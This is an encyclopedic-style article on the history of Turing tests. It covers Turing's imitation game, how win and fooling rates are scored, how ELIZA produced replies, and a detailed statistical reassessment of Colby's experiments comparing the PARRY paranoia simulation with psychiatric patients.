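# Turing tests of chatbots, from PARRY to the Loebner Prize and after

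## Turing's imitation game and the first conversational program

A Turing test is an experiment in which a person exchanges typed messages with someone or something out of sight and then says whether a human or a machine wrote the replies. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, proposed the idea in 1950 as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?" The person who asks the questions and gives the verdict is called the judge (Turing wrote "interrogator"). A person who talks to the judge under the same conditions as the program is called a hidden human.

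Researchers began testing working programs this way in the early 1970s, when the American psychiatrist Kenneth Colby asked other psychiatrists to compare PARRY, his simulation of a paranoid patient, with actual patients. The Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs, ran from 1991 to 2019 without awarding its silver or gold medal. In 2014 researchers at the University of Reading announced that a program had passed the test, but others disputed the claim. Since then, language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing, have passed under controlled conditions. Jones and Bergen (2026) reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that judges could not reliably tell several suitably instructed models from people.

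Organisers of Turing tests have told their judges different things and counted the verdicts in different ways, so a score of 30% or 50% means little without those details.

### The game Turing described

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a party game for three people: a man, a woman and a judge of either sex. The judge sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must say which is the man and which the woman after questioning them. They answer by teleprinter so that their voices don't reveal their sex. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. If asked about his hair, he might describe a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge, probably by telling the truth, but this has limited effect because if she warns the judge not to listen to the man, he can type the same warning about her.

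Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asks whether the judge will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman, so the test compares two error rates. If judges mix up the players in 35 of 100 games when a man does the pretending, a machine matches him by causing mistakes in about 35 of 100. The standard is the man's success rate, which may be well below 50%. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) adopts this scoring rule, following the philosopher Jack Copeland's reading of Turing's paper.

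Most people have a simpler game in mind, in which the judge talks to a human and a machine and says which is the human. Several passages in Turing's paper support this reading. A few pages after describing the party game, he restates his question with "the part of B being taken by a man", although B was originally the woman. He assumes that the machine's best strategy is to answer as a man naturally would, where "man" probably means a human being. His sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, none of which would help tell a man from a woman. He also doesn't explain what the judge knows once the machine has joined, or whether the judge is still looking for a woman.

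Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four line-ups in Turing's paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Most later readers settled on the simplest one. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) describes the "standard interpretation", in which the test measures how well a machine imitates a human, with gender left out. Copeland's introduction to the paper, in a 2004 collection of Turing's writings, lists the participants as a computer, a human interrogator and a human "foil".

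In the original design, the man and the machine both try to pass as a woman, so their records are comparable. The simplified game loses this comparison, because the machine has to pretend to be human while the hidden human only has to be himself. The philosopher Susan Sterrett has argued, as *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) recounts, that the two games differ greatly and that the original would make the better test of intelligence. Jones and Bergen make the related point that the judge would probably find the game harder if both hidden parties posed as women, because both would then be deceiving the judge.

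Gonçalves reads Turing's paper as a thought experiment that came out of a quarrel, and thinks it a mistake to treat any version of the game as a protocol. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that sex hormones produce behaviour no automaton could show, and had imagined a real tortoise finding a mechanical one "a disappointing mate". On this reading, the woman in Turing's game is the genuine specimen that Jefferson wanted beside the fake. Gonçalves adds that Turing regarded special coaching for the game as cheating, and concludes that nobody has ever run a practical Turing test.

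The history is persuasive, since Turing quotes Jefferson's lecture at length and answers it. The conclusion is harder to accept, because Turing also wrote that it would be easy to satisfy the conditions of the game, use a number of judges and compile statistics. So he had an experiment in mind, even though he never designed one. He didn't say how many judges it needed, and he described them only as "average". In a 1952 broadcast he added that they "should not be expert about machines". *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) notes that this condition makes the game somewhat easier for the machine.

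### The prediction for the year 2000

In the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers play the game so well that an average judge, given five minutes to ask questions, would identify the players correctly at most 70% of the time. He assumed these computers would store about 10⁹ binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes. That was some six thousand times the capacity of the computer then working at Manchester, which held about 165,000 binary digits.

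Even if the forecast came true, a judge could still be right 70% of the time and wrong 30%, clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two parties. Turing's standard for the game was how the machine compared with the man. He never says that a machine that fools 30% of judges has passed, or that it thinks.

In the same passage, he also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Gonçalves reads this as a restatement of the first prediction, with the 30% as a rough illustration of a cultural change. That reading may make the figure vaguer than Turing intended. Promoters of practical tests took up the passage because it gives a duration and a percentage, while the rest of the paper gives neither. The Reading organisers used the 30% as their pass mark in 2014.

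### One hidden party or two

Turing described both a three-party and a two-party test. In the three-party test, the judge talks to a human and a machine, knowing that there is one of each, and says which is the human. In the two-party test, the judge talks to one hidden party and says whether it is a human or a machine. Turing's 1950 paper mentions the game "with the player B omitted", which he likened to an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it like a parrot. He proposed a two-player version again in 1952, but *A Rigorous Turing Test* remarks that he gave no further details.

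Three-party tests are usually scored by win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. A judge who cannot tell the two apart must still name exactly one of them as the human, so the win rate expected by chance is 50%. Whether the judge is trusting or suspicious makes no difference, because calling one party human means calling the other a machine. Over 100 games, guessing will usually give the machine between 40 and 60 wins.

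The usual score for a two-party test is the fooling rate, the share of verdicts in which a judge calls a program human. The judge's temperament affects this rate a good deal. A hypothetical test might have three different judges and 100 conversations, 50 with humans and 50 with machines.

| Judge | Humans called human (of 50) | Machines called human (of 50) | Fooling rate | Right verdicts (of 100) |
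|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, guesses blindly | 40 | 40 | 80% | 50 |
| Suspicious, guesses blindly | 10 | 10 | 20% | 50 |
| Has some skill | 45 | 25 | 50% | 70 |

The first two judges are equally ignorant, yet one produces a fooling rate of 80% and the other a rate of 20%. The third produces a rate of exactly 50%, which looks like chance, but is right 70 times in 100. The column for humans shows the difference. A fooling rate shows that judges cannot distinguish a program from people only if they call real people human about equally often, and that share can be low. Open Culture's *Before ChatGPT, There Was ELIZA* (2024) cites a study in which participants recognised other humans as human in only 63% of conversations, so a machine that did as well as a person there would have had a fooling rate of 63%.

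Another reason to prefer three parties, according to Jones and Bergen, is that the judge can compare the machine with an actual person instead of with an idea of how people talk. They acknowledge a weakness in their design. Judges who pay no attention will also produce a win rate of 50%, which a careless experimenter could mistake for success by the machine. To guard against this, they included a sixty-year-old program that attentive judges ought to catch.

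### How ELIZA turned a sentence into a reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA in the 1960s. The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and the program typed its answer on the same typewriter. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method in full, hoping the program would no longer seem magical. A separate list of rules, called the script, supplied the program's persona, the character its author gave it to play. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who follows Carl Rogers's approach and mostly repeats patients' own words back to them.

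Weizenbaum's example starts with the sentence "You are very helpful." The program reads from left to right, looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords (the largest he had tried held about fifty), and finds "you". On the same pass it swaps pronouns, here replacing "you" with "I", so the sentence becomes "I are very helpful".

Each keyword has a list of patterns. The first pattern for "you" requires the words "I remind you of", so it fails. The second accepts "I are" with anything before or after it, and it matches with nothing before and "very helpful" after. This pattern has several stock phrases attached. The program takes the first, "What makes you think I am", adds the leftover words, and types "What makes you think I am very helpful".

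The program also records that it has used that phrase, so the next sentence that fits the same pattern gets "Does it please you to believe I am". It uses every phrase in the list before repeating one.

ELIZA also ranks keywords, so in "I know everybody laughed at me" the word "everybody" outranks "I" and can trigger the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". When "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence, the program stores a reworked copy for later. If a sentence contains no keyword, the program responds with a remark such as "Please go on" or sometimes with a stored copy. In the conversation that Weizenbaum printed, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA responds by asking whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here.

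This procedure does not represent what "helpful" or "boyfriend" means. Weizenbaum compared it to a foreigner with a good ear who understands only "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and politely asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

There is now evidence that Weizenbaum did not tidy up the ELIZA conversation he published in 1966. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers restored code from his archives and ran it with the published script, correcting some typing errors. The program followed the printed dialogue except in two places.

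### Why people credited it with understanding

ELIZA seemed to understand people largely because it played a therapist. Weizenbaum observed that if someone tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats", they assume the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The same reply would expose ignorance in almost any other conversation, but here the speaker takes it for technique and supplies the knowledge and reasoning that the program lacks.

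The instructions given to users helped too. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, reports that newcomers to DOCTOR had to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and stay in that role. The replies quickly got worse if they left it. He also notes that, apart from the last reply about the boyfriend, each of ELIZA's lines in the printed conversation responds only to the sentence just before it, and the reader supplies any further continuity.

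Shrager (2024) stresses in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that nobody has to be foolish for this to happen. People constantly make sense of incomplete remarks, and they are usually right to. Weizenbaum later compared it to a cocktail party, where a guest can keep up a conversation for a while without fully following it. The habit of projecting human qualities onto a machine is now called the "Eliza effect", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*.

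The strength of the effect in the 1960s is hard to judge because the evidence is anecdotal. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew what it was, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. He took this as proof of how well the illusion held. He may be right, but she may also have just not wanted her employer to read what she typed, whatever she believed about the program.

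A second story comes from Daniel Bobrow of the Massachusetts firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. One Saturday morning a vice president of the company sat down at a teletype and mistook a version of ELIZA for Bobrow. *A Turing Test Passed*, the typescript that preserves the story, counts it among the first times a computer passed Turing's test. It was not a pass by Turing's rules, under which the judge knows the task is to tell a person from a machine and spends the whole conversation trying to do so. The vice president had come in hoping to use the computer for a demonstration, and nobody had asked him to judge whether he was talking to a person or a machine.

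Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, and he called this "a striking form of Turing's test". He did not say how many, but he asked what experimental design would make the test more rigorous. He suggested degrading the program's replies step by step while letting people believe that a human sat at a second typewriter, and studying what difference the opening instructions made. Shrager argues that ELIZA's real purpose was research of this kind, citing the 1966 paper's title and an unpublished outline handwritten by Weizenbaum, but Weizenbaum never carried out the research. Colby, who had advised him on the programming tools behind ELIZA, later had judges test his own program.

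## How psychiatrists compared PARRY with real patients

Kenneth Colby built PARRY as a model of paranoid thinking. Psychiatrists had many theories of paranoia, but Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) objected in *Artificial Paranoia* that most were too vague to test. A theory written as a program has to be explicit, and the program produces replies that psychiatrists can compare with a patient's.

Their own theory covered what happens during an interview, but not how anyone becomes paranoid. They thought the defining feature of paranoia was a false belief that other people mean harm. In their theory, a paranoid person searches everything he hears for malice. Remarks that seem to belittle or control him make him angry, remarks that seem to threaten injury frighten him, and both make him more mistrustful. He attacks if he is mainly angry and withdraws if he is mainly afraid. *Embodied Predictions,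 Agency, and Psychosis* connects PARRY with the psychodynamic theories of the time, which held that paranoid people blame others to spare themselves shame.

The program played an invented patient called Frank Smith, a single man of 28 who worked in a post office and bet on horses. He had beaten up a bookmaker who failed to pay him. Afterwards it occurred to him that bookmakers have friends in the underworld, who might injure or kill him in revenge. He was eager to tell this story, but only to a listener he could trust, so he dropped hints and waited to see how the interviewer reacted.

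### How PARRY chose a reply

PARRY searched each of the interviewer's sentences for stored words in a fixed order. It looked first for a suggestion that the patient was mentally ill, then for the Mafia and related words such as "kill". It then checked for sensitive subjects (his looks, family, religion, education and sex), followed by topics connected with his story, such as the police or betting. Finally, it looked for remarks about how the two speakers were getting on, such as "You seem afraid of me".

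A match could also change three numbers, labelled fear, anger and mistrust, on a scale from 0 to 20. Fear and anger rose by this rule:

new level = old level + *r* × (20 − old level)

Here *r* is a fraction that depends on the remark. An insult with an *r* of 0.4 adds 4 points if anger is at 10, but only 2 if it is at 15. After each exchange anger fell by 1 point, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by 0.05, so the effect of an insult wore off quickly and that of a threat more slowly. Mistrust never quite recovered, because each rise in fear or anger also raised the lowest level mistrust could return to. Colby and his co-authors admitted that they had picked the exact numbers more or less arbitrarily.

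These levels helped determine what PARRY typed when none of the special subjects came up. If fear was high, the program answered a question with a suspicious question, and at extreme levels it ended the interview. If anger was high and fear was not, it typed something hostile. Otherwise it looked for an ordinary answer in its stored facts about Frank Smith. A compliment lowered the levels when mistrust was low, but raised anger when mistrust was high, as if the patient had taken it as an attempt to soothe him. ELIZA had no such levels. In PARRY, an offensive remark could affect replies for several exchanges.

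PARRY mostly typed sentences that its programmers had written in advance. According to Colby's draft chapter *The Central Processes of the Model* (1974), the program kept these sentences in ordered lists and deleted each one after using it. When a list ran out, PARRY asked to change the subject, and when it had used up its ways of asking, it ended the conversation.

The programmers arranged the topics of the story so that each led to another, from horse racing through bookmakers towards the Mafia, which also helped hide the program's poor grasp of English. In a demonstration, PARRY described the fight with the bookmaker, and the interviewer asked whether the man had got even. The program could not interpret the question, so it moved on to its next topic, gangsters, and typed "No one has any power over gangsters." A reader may well see a frightened man avoiding a question. PARRY's persona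 made its ignorance look like a symptom, much as ELIZA's had made ignorance look like a therapist's technique. Colby and colleagues wrote that unrecognised sentences were less of a problem for a model with a one-track mind.

The program came in two versions. In the weak version, fear, anger and mistrust started at their lowest settings and rose slowly. This version was suspicious of people but had no organised delusions. In the strong version, the levels rose faster, and the program had connected beliefs about the Mafia. When an interviewer asked about a connection with the Mafia, the weak version typed "Racketeers do anything they want", while the strong version typed "You know, they know me" and added that the Mafia were spying on it.

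*The Interaction of Inferences, Affects, and Intentions in a Model of Paranoia* (Faught, Colby and Parkison, 1974) describes a later PARRY that matched the input against patterns and then used beliefs, emotional levels and intentions to choose an action. The version psychiatrists tested in 1971 had no separate step for intentions.

### Abelson's extended test

By early 1971, 25 psychiatrists had interviewed PARRY informally, and 23 of them called it paranoid. The other two thought the patient had brain damage, because the program so often missed the point of what they typed. Colby considered this a weak test because nobody had checked why the 23 said "paranoid", or whether psychiatrists could recognise paranoia at all from typed replies.

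Colby turned to an improvement on Turing's game that the psychologist Robert Abelson had proposed in 1968. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) quotes Abelson's "Extended Turing Test" at length. A man and a woman each carry out a task, and a judge reads the typed results and says which is the man. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time. In some rounds, the experimenter replaces the man with a program without telling the judge. The judge still looks for differences between a man and a woman, and the experimenter counts how often the judge correctly identifies the woman.

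The program succeeds if judges distinguish its work from the woman's at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the rate for the man's work, and both rates are reliably above 50%. If judges are right 90% of the time with the program, its work is easier to distinguish from the woman's than the man's was, and Abelson calls the program "too male". If they are right 55% of the time, he calls it "not male enough". Success would apply only to the difference between a man and a woman, so the experimenter has to repeat the test with pairs who differ in something else, such as age or skill.

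Abelson kept Turing's comparison of two error rates but specified what the judge should know about the machine, which Turing had not done. A programmer can also learn from the result which way to change the program.

Colby and colleagues had judges assess degrees of paranoia instead of telling men from women, which they thought was a poor choice of subject by Turing. They reasoned that nobody is an expert at recognising women by teletype, and that an ordinary man may be bad at imitating one. Psychiatrists are supposed to be experts on paranoia, and earlier research had found that they agreed on it in 85 to 95% of cases. The team also asked for a rating on a scale instead of a choice between two people, and used the weak and strong versions to see whether the ratings matched the program's settings.

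### The interviews

Eight psychiatrists each conducted two interviews by teletype, one with a patient from a nearby psychiatric hospital and one with PARRY. Half began with the patient and half with the program. Three interviewed the strong version of PARRY and five interviewed the weak version. The hospital's staff had diagnosed all the patients as paranoid. The head of the ward chose them and asked whether they would take part in a study of interviewing by teletype. Each interview with a patient lasted 30 to 40 minutes.

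A computer connected the two teletypes. It held each message briefly, then typed it out at a fast, regular pace. This hid pauses, corrections and uneven typing, any of which could have revealed the program.

Sylvia Weber, one of the researchers, read every message before it reached PARRY. If she found a spelling mistake or a character the program could not accept, she retyped the message correctly. She did not alter PARRY's replies. No one corrected the messages that went to the patients, and Colby and colleagues wrote that they did not think this difference was significant.

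A person can easily read past a misspelt "hospital", but a program that searches for words may miss the topic. Weber's help with misspellings therefore gave PARRY an ability that every literate patient already had. The researchers do not report how often she stepped in, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Colby also helped the patients, sitting beside them and typing for any who could not do it themselves.

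Finding patients was difficult. The researchers prepared two patients for each session in case one dropped out, but still had to cancel several sessions because a patient could not or would not take part. They also left out interviews in which the computer broke down early. According to their 1971 report, there were four patients, one of whom took part four times. According to Colby's later draft chapter, *Validation* (1974), there were three, one of whom took part six times. Either way, one patient gave at least half of the eight interviews used to represent paranoid patients in general.

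### What the judges knew

The psychiatrists expected to interview two hospital patients. The researchers told them the teletype was there to remove cues such as tone of voice and facial expression. The psychiatrists knew that a computer was relaying the messages, but none knew that Colby's group had built a paranoid program. According to *Validation*, they learned only after both interviews that one of the patients might have been a computer model.

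Colby and colleagues thought that telling judges about the program in advance would spoil the experiment. In their experience, a judge who knows about a program stops interviewing and tries to expose it, so the questions reveal little about paranoia. They had also noticed in informal trials that when a human joked or played games instead of answering sincerely, ordinary judges could not distinguish him from a program with limited English, so a judge looking for machines may misjudge people too.

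The argument is sensible, but it rests on their impressions, since they did not compare informed judges with uninformed ones. The secrecy was also incomplete, because some interviewers suspected that the computer was doing more than carrying messages.

The psychiatrists did not know that PARRY was a program. A psychiatrist who believes that every reply comes from a patient will look for a clinical reason when one makes no sense. The ratings therefore show how paranoid PARRY seemed to people who took it for a person, but not whether they would have recognized it as a program if they had been trying to. Colby later put that question to other psychiatrists.

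### A conversation and its ratings

After every reply, the judge typed two ratings from 0 (no paranoia) to 9 (extreme paranoia), one for that reply and one for the patient overall so far. Franklin Hilf, another researcher, sat with the judges and tape-recorded their reasons. The following replies come from an interview with the strong version.

| What the psychiatrist asked about | PARRY's reply | Rating of the reply | Rating of the patient so far |
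|---|---|---|---|
| In what way he was upset | "People make me nervous" | 5 | 5 |
| How they made him nervous | "People give me a funny look sometimes" | 6 | 5 |
| Whether it was anyone in particular | "Certain persons" | 2 | 6 |
| Who they were and what they did | "Do you know how the underworld operates?" | 9 | 9 |
| What he meant | "Shouldn't I be?" | 1 | 9 |
| Why he had mentioned the underworld | "What information do you have on the underworld?" | 6 | 9 |
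| His contact with the underworld | "I try to avoid the underworld" | 9 | 9 |
| Whether he had been actively avoiding it | "No one has any power over gangsters" | 2 | 9 |

The reply "Shouldn't I be?" does not answer the question. The judge gave it a 1 and blamed the question, remarking that "this question didn't work too well". PARRY had typed the same line about gangsters in the demonstration when it failed to interpret a sentence, and it probably did so here for the same reason. The judge called the line a non sequitur, then suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly.

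Neither failure changed the overall rating, which reached 9 at the first mention of the underworld and stayed there until the patient said goodbye. A judge could give a confused reply a low score for paranoia, but could not use the scale to record that the patient seemed not to understand.

The real patients could be just as strange. One told a psychiatrist that the Hell's Angels, the motorcycle gang, would put him in the sea. The psychiatrist gave both the reply and the patient a 9. When the same man listed the drugs he had taken, the psychiatrist lowered the patient's overall rating to 7 and noted that this answer was at least fairly appropriate. The psychiatrist also suspected that the patient had picked up the word "paranoia" from his doctor or on the ward.

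### The psychiatrists who read transcripts

Eight judges are too few for much statistical analysis, so the researchers also recruited psychiatrists to read the interviews. They picked 105 names at random from the 1970 directory of the American Psychiatric Association and mailed each person three transcripts. The first was an interview with PARRY, the second the same interviewer's conversation with a paranoid patient, and the third another psychiatrist's interview with a patient who was not paranoid. The readers did not know that a computer was involved. They circled the same two ratings after every reply. Of the 105 psychiatrists, 33 returned properly completed forms.

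The third transcript, from a non-paranoid patient, was a check on whether teletyped answers made everyone look guarded and suspicious. If they did, a high paranoia rating for PARRY would have meant nothing. Almost all the ratings of the non-paranoid patients were zero. The psychiatrists could tell paranoid from non-paranoid patients from transcripts, and they rated PARRY as paranoid.

### Two differences that cancelled out

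Colby and colleagues checked whether each judge's final overall rating was higher for PARRY or for the patient. The 8 interviewers and 33 readers produced 41 comparisons, including six ties. In the other 35, judges rated PARRY more paranoid 15 times, or 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 59%. (If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true percentage.) The interval includes 50%, the percentage expected if there were no overall difference, and the researchers concluded that PARRY was a good simulation of a paranoid patient. *Validation* repeats the figures and the conclusion.

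With only 35 comparisons, the interval includes 30% as well as 50%, so it is weak evidence of equality. Separating the two versions reveals a more serious problem.

| Version of PARRY | PARRY more paranoid | Tied | Patient more paranoid | PARRY's share of untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 | 85% |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 | 18% |
| Both together | 15 | 6 | 20 | 43% |

Judges rated the strong version above the patient in 85% of the untied comparisons, and the weak version above the patient in only 18%. The 43% is an average of these two large differences in opposite directions, so it depends on how many judges happened to see each version. There were 13 untied comparisons for the strong version and 22 for the weak. If those numbers had been swapped, the same rates would have given a total of about 60%.

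The judges' ratings were not independent, because the 41 judges rated only eight pairs of interviews, three with the strong version and five with the weak. If a patient was unusually calm in an interview, that affected every psychiatrist who read the transcript. The evidence about the strong version is therefore closer to three observations than to seventeen. If every judge had been guessing independently, a result as high as 11 out of 13 would occur about once in 90 experiments, and one as low as 4 out of 22 about once in 460. Those odds don't account for the shared transcripts. Neither does the pooled result's margin of error, which must be wider than 27% to 59%.

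A second calculation used the ratings of single replies. For each judge, the researchers ranked all the replies from both interviews together and computed a score that was positive if PARRY's replies tended to rank higher and negative if the patient's did. The average over all judges was almost exactly zero, which is again consistent with equality, but the scores varied too much. If the ratings had been distributed at random between PARRY and the patient, the scores would have had a standard deviation of 1, and the actual figure was 1.68. The researchers attributed the large variance mainly to the contrast between the two versions. The average score was above zero for all three of the strong interviews, so the difference did not come from one odd transcript.

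Colby and colleagues published the split and counted it in PARRY's favour, since it showed that changing the program's settings changed the ratings in the direction they intended. This was probably the experiment's best finding, because there would be no reason to expect a program that merely produced odd remarks to seem more paranoid in one version than in the other. The researchers had also said that they could not claim success if psychiatrists did not find PARRY paranoid, or if their ratings did not reflect the difference between the two versions.

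Psychiatrists found one version of PARRY more paranoid than the patients and the other less, so the experiment does not support the stronger claim that they found PARRY and the patients equally paranoid. A version with settings in between might have matched the patients, but nobody tested one.

Real patients also differ from one another in severity, so such a difference doesn't make PARRY a bad imitation. Abelson's design would have helped, because it measures how well judges tell two humans apart before introducing the program. The equivalent would have been to give some judges two paranoid patients and see how often, and by how much, the two patients' ratings differed. Colby's team included no such pairs, so their results can't show whether PARRY differed from the patients more than the patients differed from each other.

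Colby and colleagues acknowledged that even a perfect match would not have proved the theory behind the program. Two systems can give similar answers for different reasons. They wanted the model to predict something about paranoid patients that no one had yet noticed, or to pass new tests as psychiatrists learned more about paranoia. They thought the strongest support would come from finding a treatment that made the program less paranoid and then using it successfully on patients. They wrote that they were still some distance from all of this.

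## Why Colby stopped asking which one was the machine

The psychiatrists who rated PARRY in 1971 did not know that one of their patients was a program. Colby's colleagues in artificial intelligence were curious about a different test, in which the judges would know that one of two parties was a program and have to say which. Colby called this asking the machine-question. He and Franklin Hilf doubted that the answer would help them improve PARRY. They asked it anyway, and the result looked like a success, but a second experiment convinced them that it meant very little.

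### Two transcripts in the post

For the first test, reported in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients …?* (1972), Colby and Hilf reused the interviews that eight psychiatrists had conducted by teletype. They mailed each new judge two transcripts by the same interviewer, one of a patient and one of PARRY. The judge knew that one was a computer model and had to say which. As in any three-party test, guessing would be right half the time, but these judges could not ask their own questions.

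The researchers first wrote to 100 psychiatrists picked at random from professional directories. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) identified the machine correctly. Psychiatrists know patients but may know nothing about computers, so Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 randomly chosen members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right.

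Two transcripts printed by the researchers suggest why the task was hard. The patient said that the Hell's Angels had a contract out on his life and that he wanted "a war with guns and knives". PARRY, which gave its name as Harold Smith, complained of people staring at it and of crooked gambling at a racetrack. A reader who expected the program to sound more lurid than a real patient would have mistaken the patient for the program.

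There were clues to which one was the machine. When the interviewer remarked that it was nice to have reassuring parents, the patient asked what he meant by "reassuring". PARRY asked no such questions. When the interviewer asked whether other people at the hospital got on its nerves, it typed "I shouldn't have come here." But a psychiatrist could easily attribute that reply to evasiveness.

### What a chance result leaves open

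Colby and Hilf's figures don't fully support their conclusion that expert judges "could not" distinguish the program from a patient. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of correct identifications ran from 35.9% to 66.5% for the psychiatrists and from 36% to 60% for the computer scientists. Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected from guessing, but the psychiatrists' interval also includes 65%, so psychiatrists in general might have been able to pick out the machine almost two times in three.

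A sample of 41 is usually too small to detect a modest ability. If psychiatrists could identify PARRY 60% of the time, only about 18 in every 100 samples of this size would have a score statistically significantly above 50%, and the rest would look like guessing. An 80% chance of detecting that ability would require nearly 200 judges.

Combining the two groups makes the estimate a little more precise. Together they gave 53 right answers out of 108, or 49%, with an interval from about 40% to 58%. The judges probably had no great skill on these transcripts, though they may have had some. The interval is too narrow, because many of the judges read the same few interviews. The figures also leave out the 59 psychiatrists and 33 computer scientists who never replied.

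The totals could also hide a difference. Colby and Hilf did not report separate results for the weak and strong versions of PARRY. If readers usually identified one version as the program and usually mistook the other for the patient, the total would be near 50% even though they saw a clear difference in every pair. The 1971 ratings of paranoia had cancelled out in a similar way.

In a later paper, *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973), Colby and Hilf took "some comfort" from the result, arguing that statistical tests are somewhat biased towards finding differences. That worry is reasonable with thousands of judges, when even a trivial difference becomes detectable, but with 41 the greater risk is missing a real difference.

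In 1972 Colby and his colleagues wrote that the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computing who conducted the interviews themselves. They said the 1971 version of PARRY would fail such a test because its language and knowledge were too limited. The original interviewers had asked ordinary clinical questions because nobody had told them about the program. Their transcripts therefore contained no attempts to expose it, and readers could rely only on the mistakes it happened to make.

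Colby and Hilf never ran that ideal test. They thought finding enough judges would take an immense effort and the answer would be of little use to them. If the judges succeeded, the programmers would know that something was wrong with PARRY but not what to fix.

### A version that replied at random

The researchers then built a version of PARRY that chose at random among the program's stored sentences, whatever the interviewer had typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it. Colby and Hilf paired these transcripts with interviews of patients and mailed them to 200 psychiatrists, 69 of whom judged which one was the machine. This time 34 (49%) were right and 35 (51%) were wrong. *Validation* gives an interval of 39% to 63%, which fits the share who were wrong.

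Judges had been no better at identifying a random program that could not respond to anything than one that searched every sentence for insults and threats. Colby wrote in *Validation* that a random model passing a test "strongly suggests the test is weak".

Sixty-nine replies can't prove that the random version was undetectable, just as 41 couldn't prove that PARRY was. But the psychiatrists did notice that the random version's answers were disordered. On a scale from 0 to 9 for thought disorder, meaning disconnected or illogical thinking, 26 psychiatrists gave the random version an average of 5.94 and the patients 2.99, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. As a group, though, they did not treat disorder as a sign of a machine.

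Colby later explained this by saying that nobody had worked out what human behaviour over a teletype looks like, so "almost anything is accepted as being human". Psychiatrists had common standards for judging paranoia, but none for judging whether a typed reply came from a person.

PARRY's persona must have made it harder to identify as the machine, since weak programs are easier to identify in other settings. When Jones and Bergen included ELIZA in their live test, judges took it for the human only 23% of the time.

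### Twelve scales in place of one question

Colby and Hilf replaced the machine-question with what they called the dimension-question. They mailed pairs of transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists and asked them to score every reply on fixed scales. These scores are called dimension ratings. The researchers divided the judges into three groups and gave each group four of the twelve scales, so about 40 people used each scale.

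The judges in this experiment compared PARRY itself with patients. In the table, a plus sign means that PARRY received the higher average.

| Quality | PARRY's average minus the patients' | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistrust | +2.13 | Yes |
| Linguistic noncomprehension (failure to understand what the interviewer typed) | +1.50 | Yes |
| Thought disorder | +1.49 | Yes |
| Suspiciousness | +1.47 | Yes |
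| Bizarreness | +1.19 | Yes |
| Anger | +0.92 | Yes |
| Organic brain syndrome (signs of physical damage to the brain) | +0.27 | No |
| Mania | +0.09 | No |
| Fear | −0.06 | No |
| Depression | −0.25 | No |
| Ideas of reference (taking unrelated events as being about oneself) | −0.55 | No |
| Delusions | −1.55 | Yes |

Judges asked to identify the machine had done about as well as chance, but the scales showed seven clear differences between PARRY and the patients. PARRY was angrier and more suspicious than the patients, but less deluded. It may have been less deluded partly because five of the eight original interviews used the weak version, which had no organised delusions. Colby and Hilf concluded that the program most obviously needed a better grasp of language.

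Colby and his colleagues wanted the program to resemble paranoid people in the qualities it set out to imitate and to differ from people with other disorders, not to match patients on everything by accident. Two of the psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY informally had suspected brain damage. But the ratings for organic brain syndrome were low for both PARRY and the patients, and *Validation* concludes that the program needed no changes in that respect.

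The scales also make a null result more useful, because an average difference comes with a margin of error in points. For fear, the difference was 0.06 with a standard error of 0.22, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 points higher for PARRY to 0.5 points higher for the patients. On a scale of 0 to 9, that is decent evidence that they seemed about equally afraid. For ideas of reference, the difference was also "not significant", but the interval runs from 0.1 points higher for PARRY to 1.2 points higher for the patients, so the patients could easily have scored a whole point higher. To claim equality, an experimenter has to decide how large a difference would matter and show that the interval excludes it. Colby and Hilf published the figures needed for this but did not do the calculation. The true margins are somewhat wider because, as with the paranoia ratings, the transcripts were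 shared.

### PARRY against its random twin

The researchers also had ratings of the random version on four of the scales. A different group of psychiatrists rated each version of the program, and both groups also rated patients.

| Quality | Patients | PARRY | Patients rated alongside the random version | Random version | Did PARRY and the random version differ significantly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
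| Linguistic noncomprehension | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | No |
| Thought disorder | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.9 | Yes |
| Bizarreness | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 | Yes |
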